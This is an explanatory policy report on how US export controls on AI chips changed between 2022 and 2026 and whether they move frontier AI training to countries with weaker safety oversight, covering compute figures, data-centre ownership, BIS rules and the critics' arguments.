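# Does US Export Policy Push Frontier AI Training to Countries with Weaker Safety Oversight?

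## Frontier training, data centres and who can oversee them

Companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models by running enormous computations on specialised chips, inside data centres that can draw as much electricity as a city. American firms design most of those chips. The US government decides which foreign buyers can have them through export controls, which are rules on what goods may leave the country and who may receive them. It has rewritten those rules several times since 2022. Critics worry that training may move to countries where chips become easier to obtain but governments supervise AI developers lightly. Others think export policy has little effect on where training happens, or that selling chips abroad on agreed terms gives the US government more influence over what buyers do with them. Judging between these views requires knowing how developers train a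 model, who else takes part, and which governments can give each of them orders.

### Training and inference

A model such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude consists largely of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training is the computation that sets the weights. For a language model, the software feeds in text, compares the model's predictions with the words that came next, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a very large number of times. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Frontier training is training that produces one of the most capable models of its time.

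Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. The largest known run trained Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI computing. Nvidia's H100, the chip the industry uses as a standard for comparison, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and training software might reach 40% of that in practice. At that rate, repeating Grok 4's run would take one H100 about 40,000 years, or 100,000 H100s about five months.

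Each of those chips processes a share of the data or holds part of the model, and the chips must exchange results at every step before the next one can begin, so a slow connection leaves expensive hardware idle. Developers therefore place the chips for a large run close together and link them with very fast networks, which is why frontier training tends to happen at a small number of identifiable sites. A single run can still be split across sites. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, and expects frontier developers to reach that limit around 2027. After that, developers could still make their runs larger by adding chips or by spreading a run over more clusters.

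Training compute for frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, because developers have used more and better chips and run them for longer. In November 2025 Epoch AI projected that the largest training run two years later could use chips with the combined peak performance of 2.5 million H100s.

Companies seldom publish how many chips a site holds, so analysts often describe data centres by the electrical power they can draw, in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the New Carlisle campus in Indiana first, with about 1,037 MW for its computing hardware alone, compared with the roughly 800 MW that the city of San Diego draws on average. Cooling and other overheads typically add a fifth at the big cloud companies' sites. Epoch's figures are estimates,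 some based on satellite images of cooling equipment, and it expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Colossus 2 in Memphis has about 946 MW, so New Carlisle's lead is well within that margin. Colossus 2 is the largest known site by computing capacity, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, because its chips perform more operations per watt.

Satellite images can show that a data centre exists and roughly how much power it can use, but not what its chips are doing. One data centre can run many jobs at once for several customers, and much of the world's AI hardware never trains a frontier model. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together used around 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute, and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta used roughly another 15%. That leaves about half or more for everyone else. Frontier companies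 also use only part of their compute for training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research and development, and that in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that pattern held in 2025, final runs took less than a quarter of OpenAI's total. A shipment of chips to a country is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that anyone will do frontier training there.

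### The parties to a training run

Several organisations are usually involved in a frontier training run. A chip designer, most often Nvidia, supplies the processors. An owner holds the data centre or the hardware in it, and an operator runs the facility day to day. The developer decides what to train and keeps the resulting model. Investors pay for some or all of this and can attach conditions to their funding.

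One company can fill several of these roles. Google owns an enormous fleet of chips and has its own frontier laboratory, Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company. Where the roles separate, the parties may come from different countries. A dataset from Epoch AI lists owner and user separately for each large site, including some still under construction:

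| Site | Host country | Owner | User |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Carlisle | United States | Amazon (US) | Anthropic (US) |
| Stargate UAE | United Arab Emirates | G42 (UAE) | OpenAI (US) |
| Start Campus, Sines | Portugal | Nscale (UK) | Microsoft (US) |
| Zhangbei | China | Alibaba (China) | Alibaba (China) |

At New Carlisle and Zhangbei, the owner and user are both from the host country, so each site is connected to a single government. Stargate UAE has an Emirati owner but is intended for an American developer, and three governments have some connection to the Sines site. The dataset also lists G42, an Emirati company, as a user of Lake Mariner in New York State.

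### Three levels of compute sovereignty

Governments that want AI computing "of their own" can mean quite different things by it. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, split the idea into three levels:

1. Territory: how much AI compute stands inside the country.
2. Provider: the nationality of the companies that own the data centres.
3. Chip vendor: the nationality of the companies whose chips power them.

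They then took a census of nine large cloud providers from the United States, China and Europe, which together hold about 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the providers' 225 cloud regions (clusters of large, interconnected data centres) had AI chips, and that these were in only 33 countries. Twenty-four of the countries had hardware suited to training, while the other nine had only hardware suited to inference. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries also had a domestic provider. At the chip level, most of the hardware came from Nvidia. Because a country can be sovereign at one level and dependent at the next, *Scarcity, Sovereignty, Strategy* (Ranjan and Hawkins, 2025) rejects a yes-or-no view of sovereignty.

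The census is a better guide to the concept than to where frontier training happens. It covers public cloud services but not private sites, and it counts each region equally, whatever its size. In the census, 26 of the 132 AI-equipped regions, about a fifth, were in the United States. But the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, reports that the country had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025.

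At each level, some government has legal authority. US export controls work mainly through chips, because American-designed chips remain subject to US conditions when they cross borders. Other laws apply to providers across borders. Tech Policy Press cites the US CLOUD Act, which compels American providers to disclose data they control wherever they store it, and China's National Intelligence Law, which obliges Chinese firms to cooperate with state intelligence work, including abroad. The host country's ordinary domestic law applies to facilities on its territory.

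Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct that occurs on its soil or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. A fact that supports such a claim to jurisdiction, such as the home country of the firm running a data centre, is called a jurisdictional hook. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) estimates how far such hooks extend US jurisdiction over data centres abroad. In its dataset of 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, US companies operated 18% by number but 48% by investment value, which the paper used as a proxy for computing capacity. Among projects with a reported AI use, the US share by value was 56%.

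Those percentages rest on data collected up to the third quarter of 2024, before the large Gulf agreements of 2025, and the researchers could not identify an operator for projects worth 36% of the total. A hook also gives a government only a claim to authority. Richardson and colleagues point out that the host government, the operator's home government and the government of the users whose data is stored at a site may all claim authority over it, and that which one prevails depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements.

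The three levels describe infrastructure and leave out the developer, which matters here because laws on model safety mostly bind developers. If OpenAI trains a model at a site in the UAE that G42 owns, the territory and the owner are Emirati, but the chip vendor is American and so is the developer, which decides what to train and whether to release it. When a Chinese developer rents Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, only the chip vendor is American.

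### Safety oversight and security conditions

Two kinds of rule can apply to a training run, and public debate often conflates them. Safety oversight means that developers have a legal duty to assess, report and limit dangerous behaviour in their models, and that an authority can check whether they do. Security conditions are meant to stop anyone from diverting the chips or stealing the model's weights.

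The European Union's AI Act, one example of safety oversight, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk and puts additional obligations on its developer. Grok 4's training run used about fifty times that much compute. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, objects that such thresholds ignore inference, although developers can now get more capability out of a model by letting it reason for longer or make repeated attempts. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one design might take only 10^24 in another that relies on inference. If so, even perfect supervision of training sites would miss some of what makes a model dangerous, though existing law still bases its thresholds on training.

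One example of a security condition involves G42, an Emirati firm that had used equipment from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy* (2025), the US government forced G42 to give up its Chinese hardware as a condition of an investment by Microsoft in 2024. The condition restricted whose hardware G42 could use but did not require anyone to test a model. The same is largely true of the measures that Lawfare, a US publication on national security law, proposes for data centres with sensitive AI projects: controls on who enters the facility, staff screening and hardware vetting.

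Security and safety partly overlap. A thief who takes a model's weights can also strip out its safeguards, so good security provides some safety too. An agreement about chips could also, in principle, include safety terms. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, listed what remained unclear about the 2025 Gulf deals, including what rights the US government would keep over the use of the chips, what compliance information it would receive and who could access the data centres remotely. A right over the chips' use might cover dangerous training runs if the agreement were written that way.

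The first Trump administration and the Biden administration imposed the controls to keep advanced chips from China and other countries of concern, not to secure oversight of AI safety. The conditions attached to later sales abroad reflect that aim. A country can screen data centre guards, remove Huawei routers and log remote users without having a law that requires developers to find out whether their models help people build weapons.

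### The question in four parts

The claim that US export policy sends frontier training to places with weak oversight depends on four separate claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. Does export policy change where chips go? Companies also build abroad for electricity, land and capital. The Carnegie Endowment describes grid limits, permitting rules and political opposition tightening inside the United States, and those would push some construction overseas under any export regime. Training counts as displaced only if it takes place in a country because of export policy and would otherwise have taken place somewhere else.

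2. Do developers use those chips for frontier training? Most AI chips do other work, and a host government may want them for other work. In August 2026 Just Security noted that Saudi officials had begun to stress applications over training new models even before the war with Iran.

3. Is safety oversight weaker there? The comparison has to be with the place where the run would otherwise have happened. If that place is the United States, the federal baseline is modest. President Trump revoked an order that had required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and his administration set out to abandon its predecessor's focus on safety. A run that leaves Texas for a country with no AI law may escape less than one that leaves France.

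4. Does the physical location matter for enforcement? Lawfare states flatly that US regulators lack jurisdiction over data centres overseas, whereas Richardson and colleagues see American operators as a lever for governing computing that is already abroad. Both can be right, about different powers. If OpenAI trained a model at Stargate UAE, a US law could still bind OpenAI at its headquarters in San Francisco, but an American inspector who wanted to see the machines would need Emirati permission.

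## How US export rules changed between 2022 and 2026

The US government has changed its chip export rules at least once a year since 2022, so whether export policy moves chips from one country to another depends on which rules were in force at the time. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Where a rule applies, the seller needs an export licence, which is government permission to ship a controlled item to a given buyer or country. BIS announces in advance how it will treat applications. It refuses nearly all of them under a "presumption of denial", while "case-by-case review" leaves the outcome open.

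A sale can need a licence because of where the chip is going, who is buying it, or what the buyer will do with it. BIS sorts destination countries into lettered groups. Group A:5 contains close allies. Countries in D:1 and D:4 raise concerns about national security and missile technology. D:5 lists the countries under a US arms embargo, of which there are more than 20, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). BIS treats Macau like a D:5 country for AI chips.

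Most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan and may never enter the United States, but BIS claims authority over them under the foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. Anyone who resells a controlled chip to another country, or passes it to a different user in the same country, may also need a licence.

### The controls of 2022 and 2023

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), issued on 7 October, introduced the first broad controls on AI chips. It covered advanced chips, computers that contain them and some of the equipment for making them. A chip needed a licence for China if it reached two limits, one for processing speed and one for how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia's A100, then its standard chip for training, reached both. Nvidia continued selling lawfully to Chinese customers by offering the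 A800 and later the H800, which exchanged data more slowly.

A year later BIS dropped the limit on data exchange, so the A800 and H800 needed licences as well. The new rule relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence, and an H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. Slower chips could also need one if their performance was high relative to their area. The rule took effect on 17 November 2023. *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* (2023) cites press reports that further updates were expected at least once a year.

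BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also extended the licence requirement to more buyers. Exporters now needed a licence to ship to most countries in groups D:1 and D:4, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. They also needed one to ship anywhere to a company if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. Exporters therefore needed a licence to send H100s to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur, but not to a Malaysian-owned firm there.

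The Chinese firm could still rent H100s from its neighbour. BIS had issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network was not an export, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014. US export controls therefore did not stop a data centre from serving customers in countries where shipping the same chips required a licence, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains. BIS kept that position until November 2026.

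In October 2024, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created a quicker route for data centres in countries where chips needed a licence. A data centre could apply for approved status and, once approved, receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued a rule that would have covered the whole world. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) lists its main parts as a global licence requirement for advanced chips, a set of exceptions, new terms for approved data centres and a control on the weights of some AI models. Officials called it the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Its exceptions and caps divided countries into three tiers:

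- The United States and 18 allies, among them Britain, Japan, Taiwan, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. Companies based there could obtain chips for use there with few restrictions.
- Most other countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Malaysia and India, but also Portugal, Poland and Iceland. Each faced a cap of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer did not count towards the cap.
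- Countries in D:5, and Macau, to which exporters could expect BIS to refuse licences.

Large operators could avoid a country's cap by winning approval. A company based in the United States or one of the 18 allies could apply for "universal" status, which let it build in middle-tier countries without seeking permission each time. In exchange, it had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing in the top tier and no more than 7% in any single country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. Companies based elsewhere could apply for "national" status, which allowed them up to about 320,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2027.

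This was the only rule in this period that directly limited the share of a company's computing power that could be located abroad. It would have limited a move to the Gulf but still allowed frontier training there. A company with a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in one Gulf country, enough to repeat the training of Grok 4 in about seven months.

The control on weights applied to unpublished models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Grok 4's training run used about five times that amount. Sending such weights abroad would have required a licence, with exemptions for trusted companies and allied countries. The control also covered weights produced outside the United States on controlled chips, so a frontier model trained in the UAE could have fallen under US export law even if its weights never crossed the American border. The control was meant to keep weights away from adversaries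 and did not require developers to test how their models behaved.

BIS gave companies 120 days to comply, until 15 May 2025, but gave approved operators a year to meet some of their security duties.

### The decision not to enforce it

On 13 May 2025, two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes the decision to protests from industry and from US partners and allies. BIS promised a replacement but did not settle its contents. On the same day, it warned that providing chips or computing to train models for customers from D:5 countries could need a licence if the supplier knew the models would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Because the warning was limited to those uses, it did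 not cover ordinary commercial training.

The Diffusion Rule then stayed in the regulations for another 18 months without effect. Its text required a licence for every country, but BIS enforced that requirement only for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those it also classed as close partners, and for companies with headquarters in D:5 or Macau. In practice, this restored the 2023 position. The rule's cap never applied to Malaysia and India, and the Gulf states still needed licences.

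According to Morrison Foerster, the Diffusion Rule had restated some older requirements in new words, so for about a year after May 2025 it was unclear whether BIS had suspended those requirements as well.

### Two changes for Chinese buyers in 2026

Policy on sales to China changed separately. In April 2025 the government began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to fit the 2023 limits, and in July it said it would grant them. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a rule effective on 15 January 2026 replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau. These included Nvidia's H200, which has about the same processing performance as the H100 but more and faster memory. The rule did not extend case-by-case review to Nvidia's newest and fastest chips.

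The conditions capped an exporter's sales to China at half the volume of the same product it sold to American customers. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) also required the buyer to screen its own customers so that no prohibited party could use the chips remotely, and the applicant had to list remote users from China and seven other places. Before each shipment left the United States, an independent laboratory had to confirm that the chips matched the licence application. Chips made in Taiwan therefore had to pass through the United States before going to China. The government raised tariffs on the same class of chips at the same time, so this route also brought in revenue.

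On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that supplying advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary outside China, such as in Singapore or Norway, still required a licence. Some exporters had asked whether the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule also suspended this requirement, since the rule and the requirement appeared in the same paragraph of the regulations. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that it did not. BIS (2026) reasoned that the decision could not have suspended the requirement, which was older than the Diffusion Rule. The guidance added that genuine data-centre operators who otherwise complied with the regulations did not have to stop ongoing activity.

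The guidance therefore did not remove any legal access, but in practice it may have taken access away from companies that had interpreted the May 2025 announcement as allowing more than the law did.

### The UAE rule of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE up in its classification. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* took the country out of groups D:3, which concerns chemical and biological weapons, and D:4, and placed it in A:5 alongside close allies. BIS does not normally enforce a licence requirement for AI chips going to an A:5 country, which may be why some press accounts described the change as unrestricted access. They were wrong. BIS wrote a special provision that keeps the licence requirement for AI chips sent to the UAE, and exempted only these recipients:

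- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces. State-owned companies and government contractors do not qualify.
- G42 and Core42, two Emirati AI companies.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

The exemption holds only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. Any other company, including American ones such as Anthropic, must apply for a licence or ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide on a request to join, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS bases its assessment on US security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's record of complying with export rules. MGX, an Emirati investment company, is not on the list, but BIS stated that it intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX.

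Approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. In its explanation of the rule, BIS wrote that if the two do not "become U.S. companies" by that date, they will have to apply for approval like anyone else. It did not explain what becoming a US company would involve. The eight American companies' approvals have no expiry date, so after April 2027 the licence-free route could be open only to the UAE government and American firms.

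The rule also lets the UAE government agencies and the eight American companies, but not G42 and Core42, import many other goods without a licence. The American firms can, for instance, import thermal cameras to guard their data centres. But all the listed organisations are still bound by a separate part of the regulations that restricts particular uses and users, and in November BIS added its new control on rented computing to that part. If G42 or Microsoft wanted to supply a large block of chips in Abu Dhabi to a Chinese developer, its licence-free status would not exempt it from that control.

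### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS released its next rule on 16 November 2026 and put it into force on 19 November. It is an "interim final rule", which binds companies at once while the public can still comment. Johnson notes that the department gave no prior notice. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

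The main change concerns rented computing power. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. Significant means more than 12,000,000 TPP. Knowledge in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by not asking. BIS will review applications case by case.

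The rule covers data centres "wherever located" and applies depending on the customer's nationality, so a site in Norway or Japan needs permission to serve a large Chinese customer, just as a site in Malaysia does. Johnson instead describes the rule as restricting shipments to data centres in embargoed countries.

The control also applies to changes after the sale. If, for example, a data centre in Thailand buys 2,000 H100s for local customers and a year later agrees to rent all of them to a Chinese developer, the data centre must obtain a licence itself, even though the original exporter did nothing wrong. Morrison Foerster point out that this holds even if the party that has the chips took no part in the original transaction. Operators who were already providing such services when the rule appeared have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts computing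 for commercial recommendation systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these five countries higher than normal, and the Secretary of Commerce can add others. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided that the exporter files reports, which Stan describes as monthly. Microsoft can therefore keep adding advanced chips to a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian, Japanese or French operator needs one. The exemption is wider than the one for the UAE, where an American company must be named on the list.

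The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in countries that need a licence to have advanced chips made by foundries abroad, and it repeals most of the Diffusion Rule. BIS removed the caps, the tiers and the control on model weights, but kept its worldwide authority over foreign-made chips and an exception for chip manufacturing. Repealing the caps changed nothing in practice, because nobody had enforced them. US export rules also no longer contain a category for the weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more, so a developer that trains such a model abroad will not need a licence on that ground.

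BIS justified the rental control by citing the possible use of advanced models in developing weapons of mass destruction, in cyberattacks and in disinformation. These risks overlap with those that developers are expected to test for under safety laws. BIS aimed to limit both the training and the running of such models. It restricted computing power for companies from certain countries but placed no duty on anyone else who trains a model with the same abilities.

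### What 12,000,000 TPP allows

BIS's threshold is easier to judge as a number of chips. TPP is peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, times the bit length of the operation. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

On 8-bit numbers it performs twice as many operations, each half as long, and the score is the same. The limit is then

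12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds. If 760 H100s train a model for that long with 16-bit arithmetic, at 40% of their peak speed, they perform

760 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 operations.

In a year, a company that stays within the limit can do slightly less computation than the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. BIS may or may not have chosen the number for that reason. Newer chips make little difference, because a chip with twice the total processing performance (TPP) does twice the work, but the limit then allows half as many.

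Some developers now do much of their training with 8-bit numbers, which is faster. At the same 40% utilization, the permitted chips would perform about 1.9 × 10^25 8-bit operations in a year. Frontier training would still be far out of reach, because repeating Grok 4's training run at that rate would take about 26 years.

Customers can still train useful models below the limit. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same processing performance as H100s. A customer renting 760 H100s could get that many chip-hours in about five months. The limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of "linked" data centres that share work over a network, so a company might rent smaller blocks of chips from several unconnected operators and use them for separate experiments or for inference.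 It could not easily combine the blocks in one large training run, because connecting the sites would probably make them linked.

The Diffusion Rule's cap for a middle-tier country was about 66 times as high as the new limit, and even its exemption for small orders allowed a buyer more than twice as many chips. But those limits applied to chips that a buyer imported, whereas the new one applies to computing that companies from China and other D:5 countries use remotely.

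### Events since 19 November

John Moolenaar, chairman of the House of Representatives committee on China, welcomed the rule, saying it closed gaps that China had been exploiting for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). On 17 November, China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026). House Democrats want records of how officials handled an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026).

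The first figures on commercial effects come from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, as reported in a news digest. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) counts $12.58 billion in cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule. It also reports that Nvidia told partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks put related loans on hold. The $12.58 billion is one firm's count after about two weeks, and delayed contracts may still go ahead once the operators have licences.

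Shipments already on their way on 19 November can finish by 21 December 2026 if they meet certain conditions. Public comments close on 19 January 2027, and BIS may change the rule in response. The 90 days for existing services run out on 17 February 2027. Morrison Foerster also expects disputes over whether some earlier rentals to Chinese companies were lawful, because it considers BIS's claims about them contestable.

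The outlook for a Malaysian-owned data-centre company changed three times in less than two years. At the start of January 2025 it could buy H100s without a US licence. Later that month it learned that a national cap would apply from May. In May the US dropped the cap, and since November 2026 the company has needed a licence for every purchase of advanced chips. An American competitor in Malaysia faced much less uncertainty, because the Diffusion Rule gave it a way around the cap and the November rule exempts it from the licence requirement.

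The conditions BIS set on access to chips concerned who would use the chips and how well the recipient would guard them. None of the rule changes made access depend on testing a model for dangerous behaviour.

| Date | Change | Who gained access | Who lost access | Did any condition concern model safety? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 October 2022 | First broad controls on AI chips | Nobody | Buyers in China | No |
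| 17 November 2023 | Wider controls | Nobody | Chinese buyers of the A800 and H800; buyers in the Gulf and other D:1 and D:4 countries; Chinese-owned companies abroad | No |
| October 2024 | Approved status for data centres | Approved data centres in countries that need licences | Nobody | No; security checks only |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, never enforced | Approved operators, on paper | Middle-tier countries above their caps, on paper | No; the control on weights aimed to prevent theft and transfer |
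| 13 May 2025 | Decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule | Middle-tier countries, which escaped the caps | Nobody | No |
| 15 January 2026 | Case-by-case review for H200-class chips | Buyers in China and Macau who obtain a licence | Nobody | No; customer screening, volume limits and chip testing |
| 31 May 2026 | Guidance on Chinese-owned buyers abroad | Nobody | Nobody in law; in practice, buyers who thought the requirement suspended | No |
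| 10 July 2026 | UAE moves to group A:5 | UAE government agencies, G42 and Core42 (until 6 April 2027), eight US companies | Nobody | No; record of compliance with export rules |
| 19 November 2026 | Remote-access rule; repeal of most of the Diffusion Rule | Nobody in practice; developers no longer face a control on weights | Companies from China and other D:5 countries that rent more than about 760 H100s; non-US buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | No; customer checks and reporting |

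## The case that export policy sends training to places with weak oversight

People who think US export policy sends frontier training to lightly supervised countries seldom set out the whole argument. Most of them argue for one part of it, in an article or a letter to a cabinet secretary, and take the rest for granted. Put together, their claims run as follows:

1. US export policy determines where developers can obtain very large numbers of advanced chips.
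2. Developers follow the chips and do some of their frontier training there.
3. The governments of those places check AI developers less than the governments of the places where the training would otherwise have happened.
4. A government has less power over a training run on foreign soil than over one at home.

Therefore, US export policy causes some frontier training to happen under weaker safety oversight than it would otherwise have had.

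The argument needs the fourth premise because a lenient host would matter much less if American regulators could supervise a run in Abu Dhabi as well as one in Texas.

### Restriction and access deals

Export policy could move training in two ways. The first is by barring some developers from buying chips. A Chinese company that cannot import Nvidia's best chips can rent them from an operator in a third country. The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem* (2025) described Malaysia as a "jurisdiction of opportunity" for such companies, because Malaysian law did not then control servers with Nvidia chips and local operators could rent them to almost anyone. TechSpot, citing the Financial Times, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asia this way.

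In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) makes the general argument that when governments restrict access to AI without offering a supervised alternative, activity moves from settings that auditors can partly observe to ones "where oversight is minimal". The paper is mainly about models that anyone can download, and its evidence on chips mostly concerns smuggling.

The other way is through access deals, which affect American developers and the national AI companies of host countries, such as G42. These deals let a developer that is short of electricity at home build where it can get power, capital and permits quickly. In the Foreign Policy article *Don’t Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) argued that even if the US government licensed only American companies, one developer's use of cheap Gulf energy and capital would put pressure on its competitors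 to do the same. They called this competition for cheap inputs "a race to the bottom", but they were not referring to governments cutting safety rules.

Investors can influence a company without any written condition. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a memo that the implicit promise of future funding could give investors "some soft power" over a company, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* argues that American companies that can build in the Gulf will push less for permit and energy reform at home, which would keep American sites slow to build.

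The effects of restriction and access deals can be tested separately. This matters because restriction comes from tighter policy and access deals from looser policy, so blaming both can seem like blaming the US government whatever it does. If restriction matters, Chinese developers should train more abroad after controls tighten, and less once the US government limits rentals, as it did in November 2026. If access deals matter, American developers or firms like G42 should begin frontier training in a host country after a deal gives them the chips.

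The right comparison for oversight also depends on the developer. A Chinese developer that trains in Malaysia would probably otherwise have trained in China, or trained a smaller model, so Malaysia's oversight should be compared with China's. For an American developer training in the Gulf, the comparison is usually with the United States.

### Who holds the view and what they fear

Most of the prominent critics of the Gulf deals worry about China, theft and dependence. In May 2025 eight senators led by Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren wrote to the secretaries of commerce and state that the deals encouraged companies to move data infrastructure "to the highest bidder around the world". In the letter, published in Senate Democrats' *Trump’s Middle East Chip Deals Are the ‘Art Of The Steal’*, they mentioned that powerful AI can help create bioweapons and carry out cyberattacks, dangers that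 are covered by safety testing. But they feared that China's military would use Gulf computing to train such systems. They asked for guardrails on human rights and re-export, but not for model testing.

Senator Mark Warner and six other Democrats in Congress made the displacement claim most directly. They said that data centres "that would otherwise be built in America" would go to the Middle East, and that the United States could come to rely on the region for AI as it relies on Taiwan for chips (Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Coons, Shaheen, Reed, Kelly, Himes, Krishnamoorthi on Trump’s Middle East AI* (2025)).

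Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the research organisation RAND, was more concerned with control. In Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home*, he compared the deals to the subsidies that drew flat-screen and solar manufacturing out of the United States, and asked how much control Americans would have over machines "sitting thousands of miles away in the desert". Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy feared leaks to China, surveillance by Gulf states and a dependence on the Gulf like the old one on its oil. They would have let American companies build some data centres there, but not their largest, and would have limited Emirati companies to enough chips for models a generation behind the best.

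After the UAE's promotion in July 2026, Just Security published the fullest account of what the US government had given up. According to the article, which was discussing how to protect model weights from theft, the government now had "less visibility, legal authority, and freedom of maneuver in the Gulf". The article also warned that Chinese customers could now use Emirati data centres remotely, because the licences that had limited this no longer applied. That warning is now partly out of date, because BIS's November rule requires a licence to serve large Chinese customers anywhere.

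Fewer writers make the argument about safety itself. Konstantin Pilz, a semiconductor researcher, told the AI publication Transformer in late 2024 that the more computing power is outside a country, "the less impact you have" on whether people use it responsibly. Transformer's article also noted that the country housing the chips gains influence over safety regulation.

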